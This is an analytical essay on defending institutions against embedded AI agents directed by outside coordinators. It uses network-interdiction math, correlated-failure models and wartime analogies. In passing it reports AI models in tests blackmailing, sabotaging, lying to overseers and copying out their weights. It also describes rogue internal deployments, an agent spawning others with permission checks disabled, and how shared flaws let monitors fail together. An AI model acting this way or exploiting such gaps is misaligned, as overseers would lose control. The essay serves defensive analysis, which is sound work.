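# Cutting links between embedded AI systems and outside coordinators as a defense priority

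## What the force-multiplier view claims

Companies, laboratories and governments now run AI systems inside their own networks, where the systems read internal files, write code and prepare decisions. Such a system could become dangerous because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals and behavior depart from what its developer or user intended, or because an outsider has subverted it. The force-multiplier view holds that, in both cases, the system matters mainly because it makes some outside force more effective. If so, defenders should focus much of their effort on the connection between the system and that outside force. The rival independent-threat view holds that systems on the inside could do decisive harm without any outside force.

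The comparison behind the force-multiplier view comes from the Spanish Civil War. In the autumn of 1936, as Nationalist troops advanced on Madrid, a story spread that one of their generals had spoken of four columns approaching the city and a fifth already inside, waiting to attack. A German diplomat in Alicante reported the remark to Berlin in a secret telegram of 30 September and attributed it to Francisco Franco. On 3 October the Communist politician Dolores Ibárruri repeated it in the newspaper *Mundo Obrero* and attributed it to General Emilio Mola. Historians have never found the original statement, but the phrase "fifth column" spread, along with the idea that the people inside matter because an army is approaching.

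### The terms, and a ministry

An *embedded AI system* is an AI system that works inside an institution with access to its data, tools or decisions. A ministry might have one in its procurement office that reads bids, ranks suppliers and drafts contracts, one in its software office that writes and tests code for internal services, and one in personnel that sorts job applications and maintains staff records. All three are *agents*, which are models that take actions through tools over many steps, unlike a simple chatbot that only answers questions. A careful ministry would test the software agent's work in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that its operators intend to isolate from other systems so that a fault doesn't cause damage elsewhere.

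Each agent runs on a model, which consists of learned numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model with whatever instructions they like. The ministry may not hold the weights. Often the developer or a cloud company keeps them on its own machines, and the customer's agents reach the model over a network.

An *outside coordinator* is a person, state or AI system that is beyond the institution's oversight and could direct or supply embedded systems. A *link* is any path by which instructions, information, credentials or weights pass between a coordinator and an embedded system, even if nobody built it for that purpose. For example, a web page that an agent reads while working can be a link.

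### The argument

1. Embedded systems are weak on their own. They sit in many separate offices, each handles a small part of the institution's business, and people log their work and can switch them off.
2. An outside coordinator can plan for months and combine what it learns from different offices, all without supervision, but it lacks access. Embedded systems have access.
3. Most of the potential harm therefore comes from the combination, and the combination depends on a link.
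4. So defense pays best at the link.

The force-multiplier view treats harm as roughly the product of inside access and outside direction, so if either falls near zero, the harm does too. Cutting the link is attractive because the ministry could keep its agents and would not first have to prove them trustworthy, which nobody currently knows how to do with confidence.

Suppose the procurement agent favors one supplier. Alone, that produces a crooked tender, which auditors know how to look for. Suppose also that the software agent leaves a fault in an internal service, and the personnel agent discloses who can approve emergency purchases. A hostile intelligence service that owns the supplier, knows about the fault and has the list of names could combine these irregularities to get into the organization, even though the agents and their permissions haven't changed.

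Martin and Mercer (2025) come close to stating this in *I'm Sorry Dave*. Martin once headed the British government's agency for protective security, and Mercer works on AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, and argue that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". They write that the insiders with the greatest potential for harm are those "recruited and directed by a capable external threat actor". Martin's experience gives this judgment some weight, but they give no case numbers to support it and themselves call the evidence on insider risk flimsy.

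It also supports only premise 2 of the argument. Even if directed insiders are the worst, undirected insiders could still be quite bad, so it doesn't support premise 1. Martin and Mercer give reasons to doubt premise 1: insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, the best ones may never be discovered, and AI systems tend to have access to far more information than human staff do.

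Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. It assessed the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using heavily as an autonomous agent internally. Although the model had no permission to manage access controls, Anthropic concluded that it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the six routes to serious harm it had listed. It still rated the overall risk very low, based on evidence about the model's behavior and on monitoring and security. Premise 1 describes embedded systems as scattered, watched and weak, and of these three properties, being watched seems to matter most.

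### How much access AI systems already hold

Premise 2 is true only if embedded systems have access that an outsider would want. The fullest description of such access is in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 policy memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the AI Policy Network. The memorandum reduces the US government's definitions of insider risk to two elements. The insider has authorized access to something valuable, such as information, networks or personnel, and takes actions that can damage national security, whether intentionally or not.

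On access, their evidence is concrete:

- Models run on classified networks of the US Department of War, in the environments that the Department grades Impact Levels 6 and 7.
- GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform, has passed 1.3 million users.
- Agents that personnel build on that platform may operate at Impact Level 5, on the Department's most sensitive unclassified data.
- The National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models for cybersecurity work, chiefly to search for exploitable vulnerabilities.

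Pistillo and colleagues date the sharp acceleration to the six months before they wrote, and policy is consistent with this. CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that aims for an "AI-first" force in every component (CNAS 2026). It also says that China's military is looking to build language models into its own command and intelligence systems.

The second element, harmful action, has weaker support. In research settings, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy out their own weights (self-exfiltration). Some have covertly tried to use prohibited tools or lied to their overseers. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behavior in staged, adversarial tests may not appear in real deployments. They still call the risk from these models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders. This seems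 too strong because, although the models' access is real, the evidence of their propensity to act harmfully comes mostly from the laboratory.

Their finding about the rules is more solid. Most American insider-risk policies define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so the vetting and monitoring that apply to a clerk in the ministry's procurement office do not automatically apply to the AI agent working in the same office. None of this settles whether an outsider has to be involved. The two-part test doesn't require an outside coordinator, so an insider who acts alone or by mistake meets it as fully as a spy does.

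### Who the coordinator could be

Four kinds of coordinator are plausible, and each brings something different.

If the weights of the model behind the ministry's agents get out, an escaped copy can run on computers that the developer does not control. The copy and the agents share the same training, so a misaligned tendency in one is likely to exist in the other, and neither has to recruit the other. But the copy lacks resources and has to find and keep computing power.

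The outside coordinator could be a different AI system, possibly one more capable than anything in the ministry. But there is no particular reason for its goals to match those of the ministry's agents, so it would have to influence them through persuasion or through instructions they treat as legitimate.

The case closest to Madrid is a hostile state or human group acting as the outside coordinator. A state has money, staff and physical reach. Martin and Mercer say such a coordinator could either arrange for the institution to acquire a system that is already compromised or feed instructions to a system that already works there. The embedded system only has to follow the wrong person's orders and need not be misaligned in any deep sense.

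*An unmonitored instance on the developer's own computers.* An instance is one running copy of a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how each company monitored them. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. For now, that partly supports premise 1, but METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to rise substantially within months. The companies could also redact material, or withdraw silently before approving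 the release of their information, so the report may be incomplete.

An "outside" coordinator is one that operates outside oversight, wherever it is physically located. It is useful because it can keep a plan and combine reports without being monitored. An unlogged instance inside the developer's network has the same advantage, and it starts out with the developer's computing power and perhaps some of the developer's credentials. Its link to the embedded systems never crosses the edge of the network, so controls there will not catch it.

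Anthropic makes this distinction in its list of threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, distinguishes a model that gets its weights out and runs on external computers from one that hides undetected inside Anthropic's systems. These threats require different defenses, and a developer could defend very well against one and badly against the other.

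Gaps in oversight can also open without anyone plotting them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), another commentary on the same document, recounts a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. The agent then started further agents with the usual permission checks switched off. The account gives no sign of a coordinator, but one could have used the same gap, and the ministry could create a gap by forgetting to shut down a test copy of its software agent.

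### What can cross a link

| What crosses | Usual direction | What the coordinator gains | In the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Inward | Control over timing, and a common aim for separate systems | The procurement agent favors a given bidder in a given week |
| Information | Outward | Knowledge of plans, weak points and who decides | Staff records show who can approve an emergency purchase |
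| Credentials | Mostly outward | The ability to act inside directly, under a trusted name | A login from the software office opens the code store |
| Weights | Outward | A model to run, study and retrain without restrictions | A copy of the model behind all three agents |

Credentials can also travel inward, when a coordinator supplies an embedded system with access that the institution never granted.

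For defense, the important difference between links is how long each has to stay open. A coordinator needs a path it can use repeatedly to send orders, so it loses control when that path closes. A stolen credential works until somebody revokes it. Leaked information can't be recalled, although much of it goes stale. Weights have to cross only once. After that, the coordinator can run the model with no link at all, and the copy may become a coordinator itself. Defenders can therefore still do a lot of good by closing a channel for orders in its third month, but it is mostly too late to act on a theft of weights discovered after that long.

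### The independent-threat view

People who hold the independent-threat view reject premise 1 because they think an embedded system's ordinary duties may already give it enough power without outside help. In the sabotage scenario in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, models that AI developers or governments use heavily might use their legitimate access to manipulate decisions or insert vulnerabilities into critical code. The scenario requires no outsider. The company considered such harm very unlikely while people closely review the work, and highly plausible once models routinely carry out major technical work with very little oversight. Its alignment researchers have since simulated a single agent secretly altering the work in its charge. The harm need not look like sabotage. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, uses the example of the CIA, whose deputy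 director said in April 2026 that AI co-workers would help draft key judgments within a couple of years. A model in that position affects which reports an analyst reads and how certain they sound, so it can distort a national judgment without stealing a secret or serving a foreign power. In the ministry, a personnel agent that marks down one kind of applicant for five years changes who runs the ministry, and cutting every outside link would not prevent this.

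A defender of the force-multiplier view can reply that slow, undirected distortion is rarely decisive and gives auditors years to find it. This reply is reasonable for the personnel agent but weaker for the software agent, where one bad change to a critical service could do its damage in an afternoon. The disagreement is about how much a system can do within its permitted duties before anyone notices, which varies from office to office.

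## When cutting the link is the best use of effort

A small formula makes the disagreement between the two views easier to see. It is only an illustration, and its numbers measure nothing real.

**H = a·e + b·o + m·e·o·q**

- *H* is the expected harm, in arbitrary units.
- *e* is the strength of the embedded group: how many systems it has, how much access they hold and how ready they are to do damage.
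- *o* is the strength of the outside coordinator.
- *q* is the probability that the link between them works.
- *a* and *b* set how much harm the embedded group and the coordinator each do alone.
- *m* sets how much extra harm they do together.

People who hold the force-multiplier view believe m is large and a is small, while those who hold the independent-threat view believe a is large.

### Two cases

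If e and o are 1 and q is 0.5, the expected harm in a multiplier case with a = 5, b = 15 and m = 80 is 5 + 15 + 40 = 60. An independent case with a = 45, b = 10 and m = 10 has the same expected harm, 45 + 10 + 5 = 60. A defender can intervene at the embedded group, the link or the coordinator.

| What the defender does | Harm in the multiplier case | Harm in the independent case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 |
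| Halves q (the link) | 40 | 57.5 |
| Halves e (the embedded group) | 37.5 | 35 |
| Halves o (the coordinator) | 32.5 | 52.5 |
| Cuts the link completely | 20 | 55 |

The link matters more in the multiplier case, where halving q saves 20 units instead of 2.5. But even in this case, which favors the force-multiplier view, halving q is the least effective of the three half-measures.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Halving any one of e, o and q halves the joint term m·e·o·q. Halving e or o also reduces the harm that the group or the coordinator does alone, but halving q doesn't. As long as a and b aren't negative, cutting q can therefore at best tie with cutting e or o by the same proportion. The last step of the force-multiplier argument doesn't follow, because the link isn't necessarily the best place to defend even if most harm depends on it.

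*The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) describes outcomes that occur only when several component causes are all present, which makes each component fully responsible for the outcome. Its example is phenylketonuria, a disease that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a certain amino acid. The gene causes 100% of cases, and so does the diet. Because human diets generally include the amino acid, who falls ill depends on their genes, yet doctors treat the disease through diet. When two causes multiply each other, the choice of which to remove depends on which one you can change and how much effort that takes.

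### How much easier the link has to be

The case for putting the link first therefore also requires that cutting it take less effort, or be more feasible, than reducing the embedded group or the coordinator. The formula gives how much easier it has to be.

Suppose a given budget would halve q. In the multiplier case, this prevents 20 of the 60 units of harm. Since 45 of those units depend on e, spending the same money on the embedded group does more good only if it lowers e by more than 44%. Spending it on the coordinator does more good only if it lowers o by more than 36%. In the independent case, halving q prevents just 2.5 units, so the defender does better by lowering e by more than 5% or o by more than 17%. For cutting the link to be a better use of the budget than shrinking the embedded group, it has to be only slightly easier in the multiplier case but ten times easier in the independent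 case.

A defender may not know which case is real. If both seem equally likely, halving q saves 11.25 units on average, the same as lowering e by 24%. Work on the embedded group is a hedge because it is useful under both views, whereas work on the link depends much more on the force-multiplier view being right. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, supports this hedge. It notes that most work on the threat of AI systems attacking their hosting infrastructure at someone's direction would also help if nobody directed the attack.

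How realistic are these reductions for the ministry with three agents?

**The coordinator.** Halving o gives the best result in the multiplier case, but the ministry can't do that when the coordinator is a hostile intelligence service. A national government can do more by prosecuting people, imposing sanctions and seizing computers, but this is slow. The task is different when the coordinator is an unlogged instance on the developer's own machines, because the developer can easily switch it off but will have difficulty finding it.

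The ministry can run fewer embedded agents, narrow their permissions or have people review more of their work. Each option gives up some of the labor the ministry adopted the agents to provide.

The ministry owns much of its network and can change it without persuading anyone outside. Cutting a link disrupts little when the agent doesn't need it for its job. The personnel agent, for example, can probably maintain staff records without the open web. The procurement agent has to read bids from outsiders, so the ministry can filter its connection to them but can't remove it.

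An attacker may not need a lasting link even to give orders. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an agent under an attacker's influence might decide for itself what to do inside the target, without a command channel. One successful contact could then be enough, and closing the route a week later would leave the agent in place with its instructions.

Cutting the link is most plausibly the best use of effort when the defender controls the communication routes, the agents can work without those routes, and the coordinator has to contact the agents repeatedly. I expect many offices to meet one or two of these conditions, and fewer to meet all three.

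### Choosing which routes to cut

The formula assigns one probability to a single link, but real institutions have many routes to the outside, and the defender has to choose which to cut. Operations researchers call this problem *network interdiction*. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) cites a 1955 US Air Force study of the Soviet railway network as one of its origins.

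In the standard version, a network consists of points connected by arcs. Each arc has a capacity, and removing it uses a set amount of the defender's fixed budget. The defender picks the arcs whose removal leaves the smallest possible flow from source to destination. *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs* (2008) also covers a different goal, finding the smallest budget that makes it impossible for the network to meet demand.

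The difference between these goals matters because what crosses a link varies in size. Weights are large, so reducing a link's capacity can delay their theft considerably, but an order can be a single sentence. Reducing capacity by 99% does little against a coordinator who only has to send "now", so the defender must break every route or inspect what passes.

Breaking every route takes little effort when the routes converge. If all three of the ministry's agents reach the outside only through one gateway, the defender has to control only one link. If each agent also has a separate connection to a cloud service, controlling one link is no longer enough. In general, the smallest number of links that must be cut to disconnect a network equals the largest number of routes that share no link. The ministry can often gain more by rerouting traffic through the gateway than by buying better filters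 for each connection.

The order of moves matters too. *The All-Pairs Vitality-Maximization (VIMAX) Problem* (2023) credits Smith and Song's *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (2020) with showing that most network interdiction models are Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower observes the move and responds. Here, the defender blocks some routes, and the coordinator then takes the best one left. Blocking the busiest route therefore gains the defender only the difference between that route and the next best.

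*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that a fixed probability can badly mislead a defender in this position. In its example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths to 200,000 at either one. An analyst who uses fixed probabilities predicts plan B and heavily protects its target.

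But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. Then 40% of the time he learns that it won't, and he switches to A. Protecting only B saves an expected 540,000 lives, and protecting both saves 576,000. The analyst estimated B's chances correctly, but the advice was wrong because the attacker acted on information the analyst didn't have. Brown and Cox add that the original advice is right if the attacker's research can't change his estimates much. A coordinator that can quietly test channels before using them resembles the better-informed attacker, so a defender should hesitate to put all its resources into protecting the most likely channel.

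This criticism also applies to the harm formula above. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) had already argued that such product formulas can be poor guides to allocating defensive resources, and a long-standing criticism is that they ignore dependence between their factors. Dependence could easily matter here because more capable embedded systems are probably better at finding channels, so q may rise with e. If q falls in proportion to e, halving e in the multiplier case reduces the harm to 27.5 instead of 37.5, and the embedded group replaces the coordinator as the best place to intervene.

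### Many channels

Suppose the ministry's controls have a 90% chance of blocking each channel, independently of the others. Their chance of blocking all *n* channels is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five channels and 35% for ten. To have a 90% chance of blocking all ten, the ministry would need about a 99% chance of blocking each one.

In the multiplier case, a single channel with a 90% block gives q = 0.1 and an expected harm of 28. Ten such channels give q = 0.65 and an expected harm of 72, which is worse than the 60 at the start. A 90% block rate can therefore be a good defense or a poor one, depending on how many channels there are. Perfecting the block on one of the ten channels raises the chance of blocking all of them only from 35% to 39%, while removing five channels raises it to 59%.

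These figures assume that the coordinator can try every channel without consequences, which is no longer true if a blocked attempt can raise an alarm. *Stochastic network interdiction* models a smuggler who must cross a network undetected, and a defender who decides where to place detectors on a limited budget. For the ministry, suppose the coordinator tries its ten channels one at a time. If each blocked attempt has a 50% chance of raising an alarm, and an alarm leads the ministry to shut the agent down, the coordinator's overall chance of getting through falls from 65% to 18%. If every blocked attempt raises an alarm, it falls to 10%, however many channels there are. The coordinator can try again after any block that nobody notices, so a defender with many channels should value detection very highly.

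Often no single defender controls all the channels. Economists study this problem as *interdependent security*. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines whether firms have enough reason to invest in protection when their risk also depends on what others do, starting with airline security. When the firms are identical, the model often has two stable outcomes, one where every firm invests and one where none does. In some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

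The same thing can happen among the ministry's offices. If five offices have two channels each, an office that perfectly seals both of its own raises the chance of blocking all ten from 35% to 43%. If the other four offices leave their channels open, sealing those two won't stop a coordinator who can reach the shared network through any of the others.

*Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) extends Kunreuther and Heal's model to deliberate attacks by an attacker who chooses targets. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) finds that when several defenders face such an attacker, better security by one lowers the risk of contagion to the others but also pushes the attacker toward them. When systems are highly interdependent, moderate decentralization leads to significant underinvestment in security, although very high decentralization can come close to the best outcome. The risk of underinvestment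 is a reason for an institution divided into a handful of offices to give one team responsibility for every outside connection.

### Several barriers on one path

The coordinator needs only one working channel, but it has to pass every barrier on that channel. If three independent barriers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Using three such barriers instead of one on each of ten channels would reduce the chance that at least one channel is open from 65% to about 1%.

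That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a simple correction, the beta-factor model, in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), its handbook for analysts of nuclear plant incidents. The model splits each component's failure probability into an independent part and a part with a shared cause that disables the whole group at once. β is the fraction of the failure probability that comes from the shared cause.

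If one tenth of the same three barriers' failures have a shared cause, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the original figure. Independent failures contribute 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%, and shared failures contribute 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With three such barriers on each of ten otherwise independent channels, the chance that at least one channel is open rises from 1% to about 10%.

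The NRC recommends the beta-factor model mainly for cases with little data, since it ignores causes that disable only some of the components. AI security also has fairly little data. Nobody has a good estimate of β for a monitor, a sandbox and a network filter around the same agent, so the one tenth used here is a guess.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001 if they are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these conditions, so safeguards that look quite different can still fail together. Their analysis is theoretical and covers training methods, not network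 barriers, so it provides no value of β for the ministry.

A more specific worry is that AI systems guarding other AI systems may share their weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines software that AI models write, defend and test. If all three roles use the same kind of model, the builder can introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never looks for. The paper cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as capability rises, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. A ministry that upgrades its agent and its monitor to the same new model could therefore improve each one but weaken the protection they provide together.

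Unlike a failing pump, a coordinator can also search for a shared flaw. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends multiple independent layers of defense but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because such methods focus on preventing accidents.

Dung and Mai advise researchers to favor safeguards that fail in unusual ways, even over safeguards that fail less often. The example of the three barriers above supports this advice. Adding a fourth barrier with the same 10% failure rate and the same shared flaw lowers the total failure rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time but independently of the others lowers it to 0.32%. If the ministry already has three AI monitors built on one model, a crude fixed list of permitted destinations may protect it better than a fourth monitor.

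## What wars and counterintelligence show about cutting outside support

The force-multiplier view is easier to test on wars than on misaligned AI systems, because we currently know far more about wars. In an insurgency with a foreign patron, the insurgents correspond to the embedded group and the patron to the outside coordinator, with money, weapons and orders crossing the link between them. If the view holds for insurgencies, insurgents should do much worse once their patron's support stops.

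### Insurgencies that lost their patron

RAND, an American research organization, published something close to this test in 2010. For *How Insurgencies End*, Ben Connable and Martin Libicki compared 89 insurgencies. They counted a state as a sponsor if it helped the insurgents directly, with strikes, troops or trainers, or indirectly, with money and equipment. They also recorded whether that support ended. Splitting RAND's counts by whether a state's support lasted gives this table:

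| Outside support for the insurgents | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed or ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a state, and it lasted | 19 | 3 | 10 |
| From a state, but it ended | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Only from nonstate groups, such as emigrants | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| None | 1 | 12 | 9 |

Insurgents whose state patron stayed won 19 of the 22 wars that had a clear winner, and those whose patron left won 2 of 10. Connable and Libicki call this one of their most statistically robust findings. The figure for insurgents with no outside support is less certain, because one sentence in the book gives three wins in 18 cases, while the table and another passage give one. On either count, insurgents rarely won alone, as premise 1 of the force-multiplier argument predicts.

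Unreliable support also seems to have helped little. The Angolan movement UNITA received aid from at least a dozen foreign governments and still lost. China gave it a few weapons and some training in the 1960s, and Egypt had replaced China as its main sponsor by 1967, but neither sent enough to build a serious army. In 1970, UNITA reportedly carried out less than 5% of the attacks on Portuguese forces. Its rival, the MPLA, had steady Soviet backing and took over the government in 1975. A defender who can't sever a link might therefore still gain a lot by making it unreliable.

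Vietnam fits the view less well. After the Tet Offensive of 1968, American and South Vietnamese forces destroyed much of the Vietcong, the insurgent organization inside South Vietnam, and within three years the Vietcong had only a supporting role. The North Vietnamese army, with massive Chinese and Soviet supplies, then fought an increasingly conventional war and won in 1975. In the harm formula, this is the term *b·o*, the harm that the coordinator does alone, which cutting the link to an embedded group does not reduce.

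For *Paths to Victory* (2013), Christopher Paul and three colleagues at RAND studied 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010, coding nearly 300 factors for each. Their main analysis leaves out 12 cases, 11 because the end of colonialism or apartheid largely decided them and one because its outcome was unclear. In the remaining 59, all 28 governments that won had substantially reduced the insurgents' *tangible support*, meaning their ability to keep getting recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and safe territory. Only two of the 31 governments that lost had done so.

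Popular sympathy mattered less than these supplies. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut the supplies but the insurgents stayed popular. This is encouraging for a defender who can control what reaches an embedded system but can't be sure what the system is disposed to do. However, the supplies can come from the local population as well as from abroad, and Paul's team counted both together. Their result supports cutting supplies in general but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from cutting the outside link. In *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (The Strategist, 2013), Paul explains that governments have reduced outside support through border control and diplomacy, and local support by persuading the population.

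### Why these numbers don't settle cause

Patrons can abandon insurgents because the insurgents are losing. China, for example, moved its support between Angolan groups as their fortunes changed. If most patrons behaved this way, abandoned insurgents could have a 2-to-8 record even if losing a patron did them no harm. Insurgents who lost a sponsor also frequently lost their sanctuary, so the two effects are hard to separate. Connable and Libicki call their findings "correlative and not necessarily causative" and warn that removing outside support alone may not change the course of a war.

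Greece offers some of the better evidence that losing outside support can cause an insurgency to fail. Yugoslavia closed its border to the Greek communist insurgents in July 1949, mainly because they had sided with Stalin after Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, broke with him, rather than because of events on the battlefield. The insurgency collapsed within months. But the United States had been arming and training the Greek army since 1947, so even here the loss of Yugoslav support isn't the only explanation.

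The 2013 study has a similar problem, since a drop in tangible support could be a symptom of victory as well as a cause. A government that is already winning captures weapons, scares off recruits and takes territory, all of which reduce that support. Paul's team also found that good practices "run in packs". Every winning government cut the insurgents' supplies, adapted to changes in their tactics and showed real commitment to defeating them. No losing government did all three. Because winners did so many things right at once, we can't tell from the data what cutting supplies would achieve for a government that did little else.

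Paul's team also made a scorecard of 15 good and 11 bad practices, which perfectly separates the 59 wars into wins and losses. In *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (2013), Paul, Clarke and colleagues asked a panel of experts to apply the scorecard to Afghanistan as of early 2013. The Afghan government scored +2, level with the lowest-scoring historical winners. The experts were particularly worried about the continuing flow of support to the insurgents and the government's weak commitment, and they doubted that the government could keep up its good practices after foreign troops left. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Paul and colleagues had warned that a perfect fit to past wars doesn't guarantee correct predictions, and the same caution applies to using these findings for AI.

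Lawrence (2016), however, reports in *Third-Party Insurgencies* that outside support did not correlate with insurgents winning in 83 cases analyzed by the Dupuy Institute, a military-history research group that he directs. There was also no correlation in the 62 cases that were clearly insurgencies or in the 36 that were insurgencies against an outside intervening force. Among wars with a clear winner, the insurgents won 7 of 18 when they were primarily indigenous, 18 of 38 when they had some outside support and 5 of 14 when they had considerable support.

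The two sets of results partly measure different things. "Primarily indigenous" can include insurgents with a little foreign help, whereas RAND's bottom row has only those with none. Lawrence also grades the amount of support without separating patrons who stayed from patrons who left, so his table doesn't test the effect of withdrawal. It shows that more support isn't reliably better for insurgents, and that the apparent value of a patron depends heavily on how researchers code support. Losing a patron probably hurts insurgents who have come to depend on one, but how much is much less clear. None of these studies compares the effort of closing a border with that of fighting the insurgents directly.

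### Taking over the link

The RAND studies treat outside support as either continuing or stopping. Wartime intelligence services could also keep the link running and control it themselves.

In March 1942, German security forces in the occupied Netherlands arrested Huub Lauwers, a radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organization that armed and directed resistance movements. Hermann Giskes of German military intelligence had him keep transmitting to London. SOE operators were supposed to put a deliberate mistake in their messages to show that they were free. Lauwers left his out, expecting London to notice, but SOE carried on and told him when and where it would drop the next agents. The Germans were waiting when they landed, and then used the new agents' radios and codes in the same way.

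The Germans called this the *Englandspiel*, or "England game". By the time it ended in 1944, they had captured more than 50 agents and tons of weapons. They executed most of the agents. If Giskes had just shut down the first radio, SOE would have lost one operator and probably sent another. Controlling the radio link gave him most of SOE's Dutch network, because SOE used that link to arrange new ones.

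Britain did the same to Germany in the Double-Cross System. MI5, the British security service, caught many of the agents Germany sent, while others gave themselves up or offered to work for Britain. MI5 had them send their German controllers a mixture of falsehoods and harmless truths. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, oversaw the work under John Masterman, an Oxford historian. At first MI5 mainly wanted to catch more spies, and only later saw how useful the agents could be for deception.

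The best known of Britain's wartime double agents was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. With MI5's help, he invented a network of 27 sub-agents, which Germany paid for. On 9 June 1944, three days after the Allied landings in Normandy, he reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German commanders kept large forces around Calais for weeks. His message was only one part of a much larger deception, so it doesn't fully explain their decision, but he could not have contributed at all if MI5 had cut off his contact with Germany.

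MI5's operation "Fifth Column" went further, because MI5 itself created the link. In 1941, Eric Roberts, who had worked undercover among British fascists since 1934, was looking for a spy ring at the British branch of the German company Siemens when he met Marita Perigoe, a fascist determined to help Germany win. At the start of 1942, Victor Rothschild, the head of MI5's counter-sabotage section, proposed using her. Roberts told her that he was the Gestapo's agent in London and needed the names of people who would help if Germany invaded.

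Some of the recruits Perigoe brought in wanted to spy or commit sabotage rather than wait for an invasion. MI5 let them spy, which it considered safer. One of them, Hans Kohout, delivered the specifications of the new Mosquito bomber and details of "Window", a secret method of confusing radar, all of which went to MI5. The group met in a flat that MI5 had bugged, and by the end of the war Roberts was in direct or indirect contact with about 500 fascists. In January 1946 he gave Perigoe and Kohout German medals and thanked them for their work. The group had never been in touch with a real German agent, and its members never found out.

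This case shows what an embedded group can do when its only link leads to the defender. Kohout had access and the will to betray, but he did no damage. The 500 contacts don't measure how dangerous British fascists were, because some of them might have done nothing without Roberts. Some MI5 officers objected that he was in effect an *agent provocateur*, encouraging the offenses he was supposed to detect. Guy Liddell, MI5's head of counter-espionage, accepted that this was true "in a very mild sense" but thought MI5 had no better way to find such people.

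Taking over a link can work better than cutting it. A coordinator that sees a route close will switch to the next best one, as in the interdiction models. If it doesn't know the route has been captured, it has no reason to look for another, so it keeps committing money and people to that route and sending messages that reveal its plans. Police and security companies have used this approach against botnets (networks of hijacked computers) by seizing the servers that control them.

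But taking over a link is harder than cutting it. The defender has to send believable replies, some of them true, and know whether the other side still trusts them. MI5 could check because British codebreakers were reading German intelligence's radio traffic. Without such a check, a defender could be deceived without knowing it, as SOE was for about two years. Historians also remember these operations because they worked so well, so they are a poor guide to how often takeovers succeed.

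### The fifth column that mostly wasn't there

Perigoe and her friends wanted to help the enemy, unlike most of the people governments feared as fifth columnists in the Second World War.

When Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France in the spring of 1940, people there blamed hidden traitors. The French premier, Paul Reynaud, announced that someone had betrayed the bridges over the Meuse. The Dutch historian Louis de Jong later compared such stories with the evidence in *The German Fifth Column in the Second World War* (1956). He found some real cases, notably among German minorities in countries such as Poland and Czechoslovakia, and some help for German special operations in the Netherlands. But the vast secret army that western Europeans had feared was largely imaginary, and German forces won mostly by conventional military means.

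De Jong's finding counts against the force-multiplier view because 1940 seemed to be its best example. People assumed that a large army attacking from outside must have succeeded with the help of people inside. In terms of the formula, they attributed harm that the coordinator did alone to the joint term, so an estimate of *m* based on 1940 newspapers would have been far too high. Even Madrid, where the phrase "fifth column" came from, held out against the Nationalists until March 1939.

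Fear of a fifth column has itself done great harm. In November and December 1936, Republican forces took prisoners from Madrid's jails and shot more than 2,000 of them, partly because they feared the prisoners would join the attackers. In 1940, Britain interned roughly 27,000 people as "enemy aliens", many of them Jewish refugees from the Nazis, who had strong reason to want Germany to lose.

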